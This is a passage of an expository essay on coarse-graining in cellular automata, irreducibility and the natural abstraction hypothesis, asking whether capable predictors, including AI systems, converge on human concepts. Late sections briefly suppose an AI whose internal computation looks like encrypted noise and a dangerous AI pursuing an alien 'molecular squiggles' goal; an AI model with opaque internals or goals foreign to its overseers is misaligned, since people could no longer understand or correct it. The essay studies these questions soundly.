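They had no proof for larger blocks, so they ran two experiments. In the first, they drew 10,000 rules for each of several numbers of colours and checked whether some block pattern could never appear after N steps. The proportion of rules with a missing pattern approached 100% as the blocks grew. In the second, they generated large rule tables from short random recipes and looked for a projection onto two colours. They found one more often as the recipe became shorter relative to the table, with the proportion again approaching 100%. This held even when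 they allowed only projections that assign each colour to exactly half of the patterns, which excludes projections that depend on a single missing pattern. Many of the rules with projections behaved in complex ways, so an excess of simple rules doesn't fully explain the result.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. The first experiment supports this strongly, but mostly for coarse-grainings to rule 0. It gives no reason to expect one for rule 30 or the other failures, which never have a missing pattern. The second experiment is more relevant to them, but it used randomly generated regular tables instead of the block tables of actual small rules. The suspicion that more computing power would find coarse-grainings for the last 16 rules therefore assumes that these two kinds of regular table behave alike. Even if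 nearly every rule has a coarse-graining, it may not have one worth knowing.

### More than one exact answer

An exact coarse-graining can be of little use, as an example from rule 110 shows. Write 0 for white and 1 for black. Under this rule, a cell turns white only if the previous values of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour were 000, 100 or 111. Suppose the pattern 01010 had just appeared. If its first cell came from 000 or 100, the second must have come from 001 to be black. The third then came from 010 or 011, so it would be black, not white. If the first cell came from 111, the second must have come from 110, the third from 100 and the fourth from 001. The fifth then came from 010 or 011, so it would also be black, not white. Rule 110 therefore never produces 01010. With blocks of five cells, colouring 01010 black and every other block white gives an exact coarse-graining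 to rule 0, which turns every cell white.

Israeli and Goldenfeld regard this coarse-graining of rule 110 as a transition from a provably irreducible system to a predictable one, because rule 110 is universal and they treat irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability. Under Zwirn and Delahaye's stricter definition, rule 110 isn't known to be irreducible. Under either definition, the resulting prediction is only that a certain pattern won't occur. This is somewhat useful, since a table for large blocks can leave out the missing patterns. For blocks of 21 cells, the shortened table is about 3% of the full size. Israeli and Goldenfeld note that at each block size this lowers the computing effort only by a constant factor.

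Israeli and Goldenfeld also looked for universal systems with more interesting coarse-grainings. One such system gives every cell a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits alone give an exact and predictable description, but only because they never interact with the letters. A better case is a universal automaton with 14 colours due to Albert and Culik, whose design leaves some table entries blank. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that a cell keeps its colour, they found a coarse-graining to four colours in which nothing ever changes. It picks out three kinds of persistent structure and ignores everything more complicated.

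At the other extreme, rule 110 can be coarse-grained in blocks of six cells, using 63 colours for the 64 possible patterns. This merges two patterns that differ only in irrelevant detail, so the result keeps nearly all the information and is nearly as hard to predict. Rule 146 has a similar coarse-graining with 62 colours. With larger blocks, such coarse-grainings eliminate a larger share of the patterns (652 of 2,048 for rule 146 with blocks of eleven), but they still discard only irrelevant detail.

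Rule 146 therefore has at least two exact coarse-grainings, one with two colours that is trivial to predict and one with 62 that is about as complex as the original. It has infinitely many, because rule 128 coarse-grains to itself. We can merge the blocks of three into blocks of six, then twelve, and so on, and each description follows from the one before. These extra pockets don't count against convergence, because someone who understands the blocks of three also understands the rest of the series.

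Other coarse-grainings have no such relation. As the previous section showed, two steps of rule 90 make each cell the XOR of the cells two places to its left and right. If we divide the row into pairs, left cells therefore depend only on other left cells, and right cells only on other right cells. Keeping only the left cell of each pair is an exact coarse-graining to rule 90, and so is keeping only the right cell. Both allow perfect prediction with the same shortcut, but neither contains any information about the other, and nothing in the rule favours either one.

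An exact coarse-graining sometimes matches a familiar concept. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if the space ahead is free. Using blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld found an exact coarse-graining that records only the number of cars in each block. A block with no cars is empty road, a block with one is freely flowing traffic (except right next to a jam), and a block with two is part of a jam, much as a driver would describe it. But their formula for larger blocks gives six states for blocks of four, which can hold only five different numbers of cars, from zero to four. The coarse-graining must therefore make a distinction that drivers have no word for, between two kinds of block with the same number of cars.

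An exact coarse-graining isn't necessarily useful. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney counted 182 exact coarse-grainings for blocks of two cells, but observed that many rules coarse-grain to rule 0 or its all-black equivalent, rule 255, which is valid but uninformative. They then allowed coarse rules that are sometimes wrong.

Their best example is rule 186, which differs from rule 170 in one table entry. Rule 170 makes each cell copy its right neighbour, so the row shifts one place to the left at every step. Rule 186 does the same except where a black cell has two white cells to its right, and this exception breaks up wide white gaps. Once those gaps are gone, the row only shifts. With blocks of two cells, the exact coarse-graining gives rule 128 and describes only the gaps as they disappear. An approximate coarse-graining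 gives rule 170 and describes the diagonal stripes that last. Weeks and colleagues judge the approximate description more significant, and propose ranking coarse-grainings by how much information the coarse row gives about the fine one. That standard is sensible, but it comes from what they want a description to do, not from the condition that makes a coarse-graining exact.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of a coarse description is both subjective and dictated by the system. The rule determines which projections are valid, and the observer chooses among them. This supports step 3 to the extent that preferring an invalid projection can't make it work. It doesn't support step 4, that capable predictors will choose the same pockets, because that requires something besides validity to lead different predictors to the same choice. The next two sections consider what might and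 might not do so.

A pocket of reducibility can be easier for one searcher to find than for another. When Song and Grochow searched for a coarse-graining of rule 29 by rule 51 with blocks of seven cells, one version of their algorithm needed 1,353,000 comparisons and another needed 241,000, though the two differed only in the order in which they considered the block patterns. When the researchers happened to start with the pattern 1010101 instead, the search took 60 comparisons.

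## Why different predictors might settle on the same regularities

Validity alone doesn't settle which coarse-graining a predictor will use, so something else would have to narrow the choice. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he divides into three claims in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The first is that many kinds of agents shaped by evolution, training or some other selection process will converge on roughly the same abstractions. The second is that these are mostly the abstractions people use. The third is that they mostly come from information that still matters far from where it started. The first two claims correspond to steps 4 and 5 of the argument for convergence, and the third would explain why those steps hold.

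### Chaos erases detail

Wentworth illustrates the idea with an idealised billiard table, on which balls lose no energy to friction or in collisions. Suppose balls of radius R stand in a row at equal distances L, and a player shoots along the row with a small error Δθ in the angle. When the moving ball reaches the next one, it is off line by about L × Δθ. It therefore hits slightly off-centre, and the struck ball leaves at an angle that is wrong by about (L/2R) × Δθ. The same thing happens at every collision, so after n of them the error is roughly

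(L/2R)ⁿ × Δθ

If the balls are 6 cm across and 30 cm apart, each collision multiplies the error by five. An error of a thousandth of a degree grows to about three degrees after five collisions and about sixteen after six, and the ball then misses the next one. Aiming a billion times more precisely would postpone the miss by only 13 collisions.

The total energy of the balls, by contrast, stays the same however often they collide, so someone who knew it to within 1% at the start still knows it to within 1% after a million collisions. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. For gas molecules in a sealed, insulated container, the corresponding quantities are energy, number of molecules and volume. Physicists describe a gas that has settled down by these same quantities, or by equivalents such as temperature and pressure.

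The mechanism needs only a system that amplifies small errors and a predictor with some uncertainty about the starting state. Any such predictor eventually has the same few quantities left to work with. The motion is deterministic, so no information disappears, but the starting angle has endlessly many digits, and each collision makes the outcome depend on digits further along. More computing power doesn't help, since no calculation can supply digits that nobody has measured. (Pseudorandom processes, which look random only to predictors with limited computing power, can also erase detail, as the section on what more computing power reveals explains.)

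An observer's interest in a detail doesn't make it predictable. Someone who wants to know where one particular gas molecule will be in an hour can predict its position no better than someone who knows only the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules, unless they can measure the gas extremely precisely now. This supports convergence better than the coarse-graining results do, because an observer of rule 146 could choose which relevant details to give up, whereas collisions in a gas remove most of that choice.

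Wentworth's telephone theorem is a more general result that replaces "much later" with "far away". It applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours. In such worlds, the only information that matters over arbitrarily long distances is information that gets passed on almost perfectly at every stage. Which information survives can depend on the direction. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, imagines a house with one antenna that beams out *The Simpsons* and another that beams out the residents' heart rates. Wentworth agrees that different information survives along the two beams. Two predictors in different places may therefore receive different summaries of the same house.

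The billiard argument shows that some quantities survive, but not that only a few do. Wentworth treats the number as an empirical question. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and a summary that left out only ten million of their coordinates would be useless. For gases, three numbers turn out to be enough. Living things and machines, however, have mechanisms that preserve a great deal of detail. Cells copy their genes with few errors over many generations, and a hard drive preserves billions of bits despite the thermal motion of its atoms. Because so much detail survives, a predictor in a world with libraries and genomes still has to choose what to track.

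A quantity can also be a useful summary even when the error in it grows exponentially. Suppose a biologist estimates a colony at 1,000 bacteria, give or take 1%, and the colony doubles every hour. After ten hours the possible error has grown from 10 bacteria to 10,240, but it is still 1% of the total.

Some human concepts don't seem to come from erasure. Suppose a document describes an ancient event of which hardly any other trace remains. Even an excellent historian may find no physical evidence of whether the document is accurate, while the number of letters in it is easy to check. Yet people naturally call documents accurate and rarely count their letters. Wentworth concedes that physical chaos doesn't produce every human abstraction. He maintains that the wider idea, a summary of whatever information is relevant "far away" in some sense, still covers accuracy. In his view, accuracy summarises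 a relation between somebody's model of the world and the world itself, so explaining it requires models of models.

That may be right, but it weakens the argument for convergence. On the billiard table, physics determines which quantities survive. When the concept is about models, what survives also depends on which models a predictor keeps and which other minds it has reason to think about.

### Complicated behaviour can average out

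Large-scale laws might also be simple *because* the small-scale behaviour is so complicated. Jonathan Gorard, who works with Wolfram on a project in fundamental physics, holds this view. The project models the universe as simple rules repeatedly rewriting a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two points. According to Edge's *Computation All the Way Down*, general relativity, the standard theory of gravity, emerges in this model from the pattern of which events affect which. In The Last Theory's podcast episode *Why I changed my mind about computational irreducibility with Jonathan Gorard* (2023), the host explains that he and Gorard both used to regard general relativity and quantum mechanics as examples of reducibility, meaning shortcuts through the step-by-step rewriting. Gorard now thinks they are consequences of irreducibility.

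Several of the concepts he mentions in the episode belong to the classic derivation of fluid mechanics from colliding molecules, which shows what such a claim could mean. Nobody can follow all the molecules, so the derivation assumes *molecular chaos*, meaning that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are statistically unrelated. The assumption is plausible because the many collisions scramble any earlier relation between the two velocities. With it, the Boltzmann equation describes how many molecules have each velocity at each place, without tracking any individual molecule. If conditions change little between collisions, a further approximation leads to the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use for air and water. These equations contain only large-scale quantities such as density, flow speed and pressure.

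A cellular automaton shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose each cell in a row is black with probability p, independently of the others. Rule 30 turns a cell black after 100, 011, 010 or 001, so the proportion of black cells after one step is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)²)

If we start with 10% black, this gives 25.2%. If we assume the cells are still independent and keep applying the formula, we get 47.0%, 51.3% and 49.3%, and the values settle at 50%. This apparently simple large-scale law for rule 30 is badly wrong by the second step. The correct value there is 22.5%, which we get by going through every pattern of the five starting cells that affect a given cell two steps later. Neighbouring cells have starting cells in common, so they are no longer independent after one step. Assuming independence works far better in a thin gas, where two molecules that have just collided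 will usually hit many others before they meet again.

If the starting cells are set by fair coin flips, 50% is exactly right at every step for both rule 30 and rule 90. Rule 90 has a shortcut, so irreducibility isn't necessary for a simple statistical law. It isn't sufficient either, since a computer can run an irreducible computation in which changing one bit in memory changes everything on the screen an hour later. Averaging requires the small-scale details to become nearly independent of each other. Irreducible behaviour may be a good reason to expect this, but it doesn't guarantee it.

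Wolfram explains the same laws somewhat differently. He traces the second law of thermodynamics, general relativity and quantum mechanics to irreducibility combined with the limited computing power of "observers like us". Gorard's position, as the podcast summarises it, is that irreducibility is the source of the laws, while Wolfram thinks they also depend on an observer who can't follow the details. This matters for convergence because, on Wolfram's account, an observer unlike us might find different laws. But the two accounts are closer than they seem. The density of a gas is a fact about its molecules, so an observer who could track every molecule could still calculate it, but wouldn't need it to predict the gas. The Navier–Stokes equations are also a pocket of reducibility on either account, since they predict the flow without following the molecules. Gorard's change of mind is about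 where such pockets come from.

Averaging makes convergence more likely because very different small-scale rules can lead to the same large-scale law. Air and water are made of different molecules that interact differently, but the Navier–Stokes equations describe both, with different values for properties such as viscosity. A predictor can find these equations by watching fluids, without knowing anything about molecules, so two predictors with opposite theories of matter could both find them.

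### Doing without abstractions is expensive

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike. One of his examples is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. The player moves a cursor, can flip the colour of the square under it, and earns a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A program that treats every square separately can play perfectly, but it needs one instruction for each colour of each square, or 72 in all. A program with the categories "top half" and "bottom half" needs only four instructions, plus a definition of the halves. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, the first program would need two million instructions, while the second would still need four.

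Harwood points out that a training process that penalises long programs would favour the program that uses categories, while one with no such penalty might produce the square-by-square program. Both would get a perfect score, but only the first would contain the abstraction. He concludes that systems need similar constraints before they converge.

A defender of the hypothesis replies, in the discussion below the essay, that the constraints don't have to be similar. They only have to reward fairly general capabilities, and the system has to acquire those capabilities. If such systems failed to converge under different constraints, the defender says, that would be a standard way of refuting the hypothesis. An agent can in principle do without natural abstractions, but it would need far more computation or data. It might need exponentially more computation, for example, if it simulated everything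 at the level of quantum mechanics. If it instead used abstractions that don't fit the world, its predictions would be wrong. On this view, reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use natural abstractions, although different agents may use different ones from the available set.

The claim about exponential computation is easy to believe. A conventional computer needs about 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or 10⁹⁰, to represent an arbitrary quantum state of 300 two-state particles. A glass of water contains vastly more particles, so no realistic increase in computing power would let a machine predict the water's behavior by representing its quantum state in this way.

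Wentworth argues in his interview with AXRP that data can be just as scarce. An image file of a million binary digits can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, and a concept such as "apple" divides these into apples and non-apples. A learner that considered every possible division equally likely would need to see almost all the images with their labels. Babies learn the word from one or two examples, so they must already treat only a tiny fraction of possible concepts as serious candidates. Natural abstractions would explain which ones. The example shows that learners must rule out most concepts in advance, but it doesn't show that the structure of the world determines which ones remain, because babies also have similar brains, which could give them all the same candidates.

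The argument that predictors converge because they need to save computation has a more general gap. It shows that using good abstractions takes less computation than using none, but convergence depends on how the good abstractions compare with each other. Under rule 90, keeping the left cell of each pair takes exactly as much computation as keeping the right cell, so saving computation is no reason for a predictor to choose one over the other.

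The defender answers that any environment offers a discrete set of natural abstractions, not a continuous range. If so, a few descriptions would stand out clearly from the rest, as step 4 requires. This is an empirical claim, and the discussion offers no measurements to support it. At least one cellular automaton doesn't fit it well. In rule 30, the columns near the right-hand edge repeat, and the bounds on their periods grow steadily from one column to the next, with no obvious point at which every sensible predictor would stop. Physical environments may be more sharply divided, but that has to be checked case by case.

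### When one predictor's concept must follow from another's

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have proved a theorem about when two predictors' concepts must be translatable. It concerns *latents*, variables that a predictor doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. The temperature of a gas is a latent for someone who sees only how its molecules move. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) calls a latent Λ *natural* over two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

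- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, either observation tells you nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. You can work out Λ from either observation alone.

Suppose a factory fills each bag with toy bricks of one colour, with the same random mix of shapes in every bag. Alice and Bob each try to predict two bricks from the same bag. Alice's latent is the colour. It satisfies mediation, because once she knows the colour, seeing the shape of one brick doesn't help her predict the shape of the other. It also satisfies redundancy, because she can read the colour off either brick. Bob's latent is the batch number on the bag, and the factory makes many batches in each colour. The batch number satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because nobody can work it out from a brick. Bob can always get Alice's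 latent from his by looking up the batch's colour, but Alice can't work out the batch number from the colour.

The theorem says that this is no accident. Assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations and that both of their latents satisfy mediation. Then Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's,

Λ(Alice) = g(Λ(Bob)),

whatever latent Bob has chosen, if and only if Alice's latent is natural. In the terms used earlier, Bob's description refines Alice's.

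Naturalness is enough because it leaves Alice's latent with a single value for each value of Bob's. When Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, by mediation. By redundancy, Alice can calculate her latent from either X₁ or X₂ and always get the same result. The two results are therefore independent but always agree, which is possible only if neither varies. Similarly, two separate dice can always show the same number only if both are loaded to show that number every time.

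Conversely, suppose Alice's latent must be a function of whatever latent Bob chooses. Bob can choose X₁ itself, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He can equally choose X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and of X₂ separately, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts satisfy the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors, measured in bits of entropy. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Both batches usually give the same answer, except when the coin is nearly fair. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's answer. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias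 then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

The theorem also bears on the billiard table. If a system runs long enough for chaos to scramble everything except the energy, its starting and later states are approximately independent given the energy, and the energy can be determined from either state. The energy is therefore an approximate natural latent between the two states. Similarly, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate natural latent between separate regions of the container, because it can be measured in either region and the molecules in the two regions are otherwise nearly unrelated.

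An exact natural latent exists only if the two observations always match in some feature and are independent once you know that feature. If a factory mixed its colours so that two bricks from a bag matched only 70% of the time, you couldn't reliably infer a common colour from either brick, and Alice would lose her guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell accept that interesting cases usually involve approximate natural latents.

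The guarantee of translation between people and a machine therefore depends on whose concept is natural. If only the machine's concept is natural, people can work it out from their own, provided theirs satisfies mediation. If only the human concept is natural, the machine can likewise work it out from its own, but people have no guarantee of working out the machine's. If both are natural, each can be worked out from the other.

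The theorem also assumes that the two predictors agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide them into X₁ and X₂. It gives no guarantee about observations on which a machine and people disagree, and those may be the ones that make the machine matter to us, because it predicts them better than people do. The theorem can still apply to observations on which they agree.

#### Translation can be possible and still impractical

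The theorem doesn't address how hard the shared variable is to compute. Wentworth and Lorell say that one latent determines another when knowing the first leaves little or no entropy in the second. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* notes that this may not imply that the second is "determined" in any other sense.

A guarantee that a translation exists is weaker than a guarantee that anyone can carry it out, and the same is true of refinements in general. Suppose both observations display the same number, which is the product of two primes with thousands of digits each. Bob's latent is the product, and Alice's is the pair of primes. Each determines the other completely, so if nothing else connects the observations, both latents are natural and the theorem treats them as equivalent. Alice can multiply her primes in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for Bob to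 recover them from the product.

The theorem also does not establish that a capable predictor will use a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that it will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, in the sense that every other such variable contains all of its information. A system that has to pass what it knows through a narrow channel should therefore tend to keep the natural latent and drop the rest. This would supply the ranking that the argument from limited resources lacks, at least where a natural latent exists and memory is the scarce resource. A predictor with plenty of memory but little time might instead use a larger variable that is quicker to compute.

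Wentworth told AXRP that good performance alone doesn't force a system to have recognisable concepts. A system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, and act perfectly while its internal computation looked like noise. He expects convergence to come from robustness instead, because evolution and training tend to favour strategies that still work after small changes to the system or its data. At the time of the interview, his mathematics didn't address which agents would converge.

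Some later work aims to make natural latents easier to find. A looser, *stochastic* version of the definition doesn't require either observation to determine the latent exactly. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a researcher can test for it in a dataset by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The result in the title would make this test useful, because finding a stochastic natural latent would then show that an exactly or approximately determined one exists too. The original proof, from August 2025, contained an invalid step, and a replacement followed in August 2026. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, introduced in *Condensation*, has similar aims. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* describes the theory as giving conditions under which two agents will, or won't, use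 the same latent variables.

### How far the shared scale reaches

The case for convergence is strongest for physical quantities that two predictors observe at the same scale. For a gas in a closed box, every mechanism leads to much the same description. Collisions erase molecular detail, averages follow simple laws, calculating with averages takes far less computation than tracking molecules, and temperature is a natural latent between distant parts of the box. An AI that predicted such gases well without anything equivalent to temperature would be very surprising.

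Natural latents may extend this beyond physics. The members of a tree species resemble each other because they share most of their genome. Given that shared sequence, distant trees are nearly independent, and a moderate sample of trees is enough to estimate the sequence. Biologists inferred that something must carry this information long before anyone could read DNA, so predictors can agree that a latent exists before they know its value.

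But the agreement depends on the scale. Over a hundredth of a nanosecond, a molecule in ordinary air usually hits nothing, and its position and velocity predict very well where it will be. A predictor that worked only at that scale would have little use for temperature. None of the mechanisms makes two predictors look at the same scale, have the same senses or want to predict the same things. The next section considers what happens when they differ in these ways. The mechanisms also give little reason to expect shared concepts such as "accurate" or "funny", which concern how minds interpret things. Predictors could share those concepts because their minds are similar, even if nothing in physics singles them out.

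## Why different predictors might settle on different regularities

Two predictors under the same physical laws can still receive different information about the world. In a 2025 essay, Wolfram gives the example of an animal that relies mainly on smell, as dogs do. Light travels in straight lines, so an animal that relies on sight can describe its surroundings by shapes and positions. Odours drift with the air and spread by diffusion, so the smell-based animal would have to describe moving plumes instead. People sort colours along three dimensions (red, green and blue), whereas odours probably vary along several hundred. Wolfram expects such an animal to form concepts too, but they might be useful only in an environment "built for smell".

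Even counting may depend on the senses. In a question-and-answer session in November 2025, Wolfram said that people count because they handle solid objects such as pebbles. He said a creature living in a gas might perceive only changes in the flow around it and never pick out separate things to count. That seems a little strong, since a gas can contain whirls that last long enough to count, but the creature would have much less reason to start counting than people do.

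Time scale matters as well. A human brain takes milliseconds to register what the eyes receive. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so by then it has arrived from everything nearby, and people experience their surroundings as all present at once. Wolfram imagines a brain that runs a million times faster, as digital electronics does. Light travels only 30 cm in a nanosecond, so if someone with such a brain switched on a lamp beside them, they would see a wall one metre away light up about 33 nanoseconds before a wall six metres away.

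Such a brain would also register individual photons. Suppose a spot in the eye receives a million photons per millisecond on average. That number varies randomly by about a thousand, or 0.1%, so the light looks steady to us. The faster brain would receive one photon per nanosecond on average, and none in more than a third of nanoseconds. It could still add up photons to get something like our brightness, but other effects would be more obvious to it.

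A predictor's abilities also affect which regularities are worth its attention. People can fly helicopters, but Wolfram notes that they never managed to control quadcopters, which have four separate rotors, until digital flight controllers took over most of the task. The pilot now thinks about climbing, tilting and turning, while the controller calculates the rotor speeds. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) takes a similar example from William Wimsatt. A bird that eats insects tracks them one by one, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants, treating them as a quantity, like water, rather than as individuals.

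### What a learner starts with

Even with the same senses, time scale and abilities, two learners can continue the same data differently. Suppose both have seen 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. A learner that favours constant ratios predicts 32. Another favours polynomials of the lowest possible degree, so it takes the differences between neighbouring numbers (1, 2, 4, 8), then the differences between those (1, 2, 4), and so on until a single 1 is left. It assumes that this last difference stays at 1 and predicts 31.

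Two predictors that have seen the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 can reasonably disagree about the next one. It is 32 if the numbers count a bacterium and its descendants after each doubling, but 31 if they are the most regions you can get by marking points on a circle and joining every pair with a straight line. Seeing the sixth number would show which prediction was right, so differences in built-in assumptions matter most where data are scarce or the situation is new.

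People and machines may have similar assumptions. Wolfram finds it remarkable that fairly simple artificial neural networks generalise in roughly the same way as people, and suggests that brain-like systems share universal features. Such shared features would favour convergence. But he also observes that, in practice, "appropriate" generalisation tends to mean whatever people would do. Engineers therefore have a reason to keep designs that generalise as people do, and this selection may explain part of the similarity.

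The concepts a predictor already has affect which ones it finds next. Wolfram says that once people have a word such as "blog", they can think about blogs more easily and tend to notice or create more of them. He also points out how late people arrived at a notion of weight that didn't depend on whether they were weighing figs or wool. In the 2025 session, he said that people commonly use about half a dozen sets of axioms, or starting assumptions, in mathematics. He has generated many others by computer and worked out their consequences. Each is a possible field of mathematics that nobody has had a reason to study. He also said that the natural mathematics for AI systems would differ from ours to some extent, and that people would probably shrug at it.

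Dennett gives an example of how much computation a single concept can save. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a grid, in which each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. It can contain a universal computer, so it can run a program that plays chess against itself. A self-reproducing version of such a computer would cover about 10¹³ cells and would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see all of it. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess could often predict what it would do next by working out a good move, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. A person who had never heard of chess would be very unlikely to find this shortcut, however carefully they looked.

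### What Wolfram expects observers to share

Wolfram holds that the core laws of physics are inevitable for any observer that has bounded computing power and believes it persists through time with a single thread of experience. He regards both properties as essential to anything brain-like, so he expects bigger brains of the same kind to find the same core laws.

Beyond those laws, he expects infinitely many towers of abstraction, and he says the one people have built reflects "the particular arc of human intellectual history". The two claims are compatible. A dog and its owner are subject to the same physics, but only the owner has the concept of money. Even if every capable AI discovered general relativity, we would not know whether it had our concepts of a promise, a species or a traffic jam.

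The first claim is also less certain than the second, because it depends on Wolfram's own research programme in fundamental physics. He says in the same essay that our physical size, much bigger than molecules and much smaller than the universe, is important for the particular laws we experience, so the two properties may not fully determine those laws. Also, not every AI would necessarily have the second property. He imagines a language model that produces a graph of branching and merging texts, which he thinks would take a different architecture and not just more neurons. In his earlier essay on alien intelligence, he writes that an explorer of arbitrary computations should expect to find reducibility everywhere, but that it would typically be "alien stuff", which might have the character of science without resembling ours.

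### Two real patterns in the same data

Dennett argues that two observers can find different patterns in the same data without either being wrong. He calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element, whether or not anyone can come up with that description.

His example is a frame of 900 dots in ten rows. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting and ending with black, which makes five black bars. A list of every dot takes 900 binary digits. If random noise has flipped 1% of the dots, you can state the rule and then give the positions of the nine exceptions. Each position takes ten digits, so the exceptions take 90. If noise has flipped a quarter of the dots, this method needs 2,250 digits for the exceptions alone, more than the plain list. But a more efficient code needs only about 730 digits plus the rule, so the bars are still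 a real pattern by his definition. If noise has flipped half of the dots at random, no code can be expected to be shorter than the plain list.

Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a high rate of error. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern takes more work but is wrong only 5% of the time. Both get rich, and Jones sees no reason to call his own pattern an illusion.

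Suppose Jones is wrong 25% of the time and Brown 5%, and both bet a dollar at even odds. Jones gains 50 cents per bet on average and Brown gains 90. If Brown needs twice as long for each prediction, Jones makes $30 from 60 bets in the time Brown makes $27 from 30. But if a wrong bet costs ten dollars and a right one still wins only one, Jones loses $1.75 per bet on average and Brown gains 45 cents. Which pattern is better depends on how long each prediction takes and how much an error costs. Dennett says that people rarely make such choices deliberately, because genetic evolution has built them into our senses and cultural evolution into our culture. Scientists make them too, for instance when they use Newton's mechanics for everyday calculations although Einstein's is more accurate.

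Brown's pattern includes Jones's and adds to it, but two real patterns can also be unrelated. Suppose that in a second game Jones expects odd-numbered dots to be black and even-numbered ones white, while Brown expects every third dot to be white and the rest black. When they predict the same color for a dot, the dot is that color, and when they disagree, a coin flip decides.

| Dot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
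|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones predicts | black | white | black | white | black | white |
| Brown predicts | black | black | white | black | black | white |
| Actual colour | black | coin flip | coin flip | coin flip | black | white |

If the game goes on like this, each of them is right 75% of the time. A third player who knew both patterns would also be right 75% of the time, but would know which half of the guesses were certain and could bet only on those.

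The Bactra Review of *Brainchildren*, a collection of Dennett's essays, argues that the choice of pattern is narrower than he suggests if the aim is to predict a random source rather than record one particular signal. A known technique builds the smallest model that has all the predictive power the signal allows, although when the review was written nobody had proved that this model is unique. In the second game, such a model would have to use both patterns. Jones and Brown would therefore come to agree if they both wanted all the available predictive power and had the resources to get it. They differ because each settles for a different model with less than the full predictive power.

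A more permissive view of patterns would make divergence even easier. According to *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, any data set can be regarded as a fairly simple pattern plus noise. That is true, but many of these combinations fail Dennett's test. If coin flips decide whether each dot in a row is black or white, describing the row as "all black, with noise" saves nothing, because you still have to list about half of the dots as exceptions.

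A person and a machine may disagree because one of them is wrong, since some apparent patterns aren't there. Millhouse, whose work builds on Dennett's, told the Santa Fe Institute that people are "on a hair-trigger" as pattern-finders. He mentions the researchers who, as a warning to neuroscientists, scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective.

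### Do abstractions depend on goals?

Jones and Brown have the same goal, but other predictors may not. Soto asked Wentworth about this case in a conversation he published as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024). Soto suggested that pressure is a useful summary of a gas because people care about large-scale patterns, but that it wouldn't be useful to someone who cared only about the position of one molecule.

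Wentworth gave the answer from chaos described in the previous section, that nobody can predict the molecule's later position any better than the usual summary of pressure, volume and temperature allows. Soto objected that the pressure gives no information about where the molecule is, so tracking the pressure wouldn't help. Both points are correct. The volume limits where the molecule can be, pressure and temperature add practically nothing, and no feasible measurement would improve the prediction much. Someone trying to predict the position could therefore keep the volume and drop the pressure and temperature. This is compatible with Wentworth's position. He said that predictors can't choose which coarse states to track, because their observations determine what they can distinguish, which leaves them free only to discard more information.

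Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses, and possibly on its goals, and Wentworth agreed. Soto then asked about an AI that had developed a goal involving "molecular squiggles" and concepts suited to it. Wentworth replied that some goals reward general intelligence. He compared them to a game whose players don't learn until late what counts as winning. Until then, they do best to collect resources, information and general-purpose tools, and to develop the ability to learn new abstractions quickly. He claimed that people have this ability, so they could learn basically any natural abstraction if they needed to. He expected a dangerous and highly useful AI to have the same ability.

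Soto added that predictors can extend their senses. People can't see infrared light, for example, but they can build thermal cameras. He thought it reasonable to expect such tools to make different predictors' abstractions more alike, though he wanted more quantitative arguments.

In his reply, Wentworth defends comprehensibility more than convergence. Step 4 of the argument is that capable predictors choose the same pockets, whereas he claims that people could learn the pockets a machine has chosen. This would be enough for step 6 even if step 4 were false. But nobody in the conversation tests the claim, and it assumes that people would know which regularity to pay attention to, when finding that out was the hard part in the chess example.

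### Convergence through shared human data

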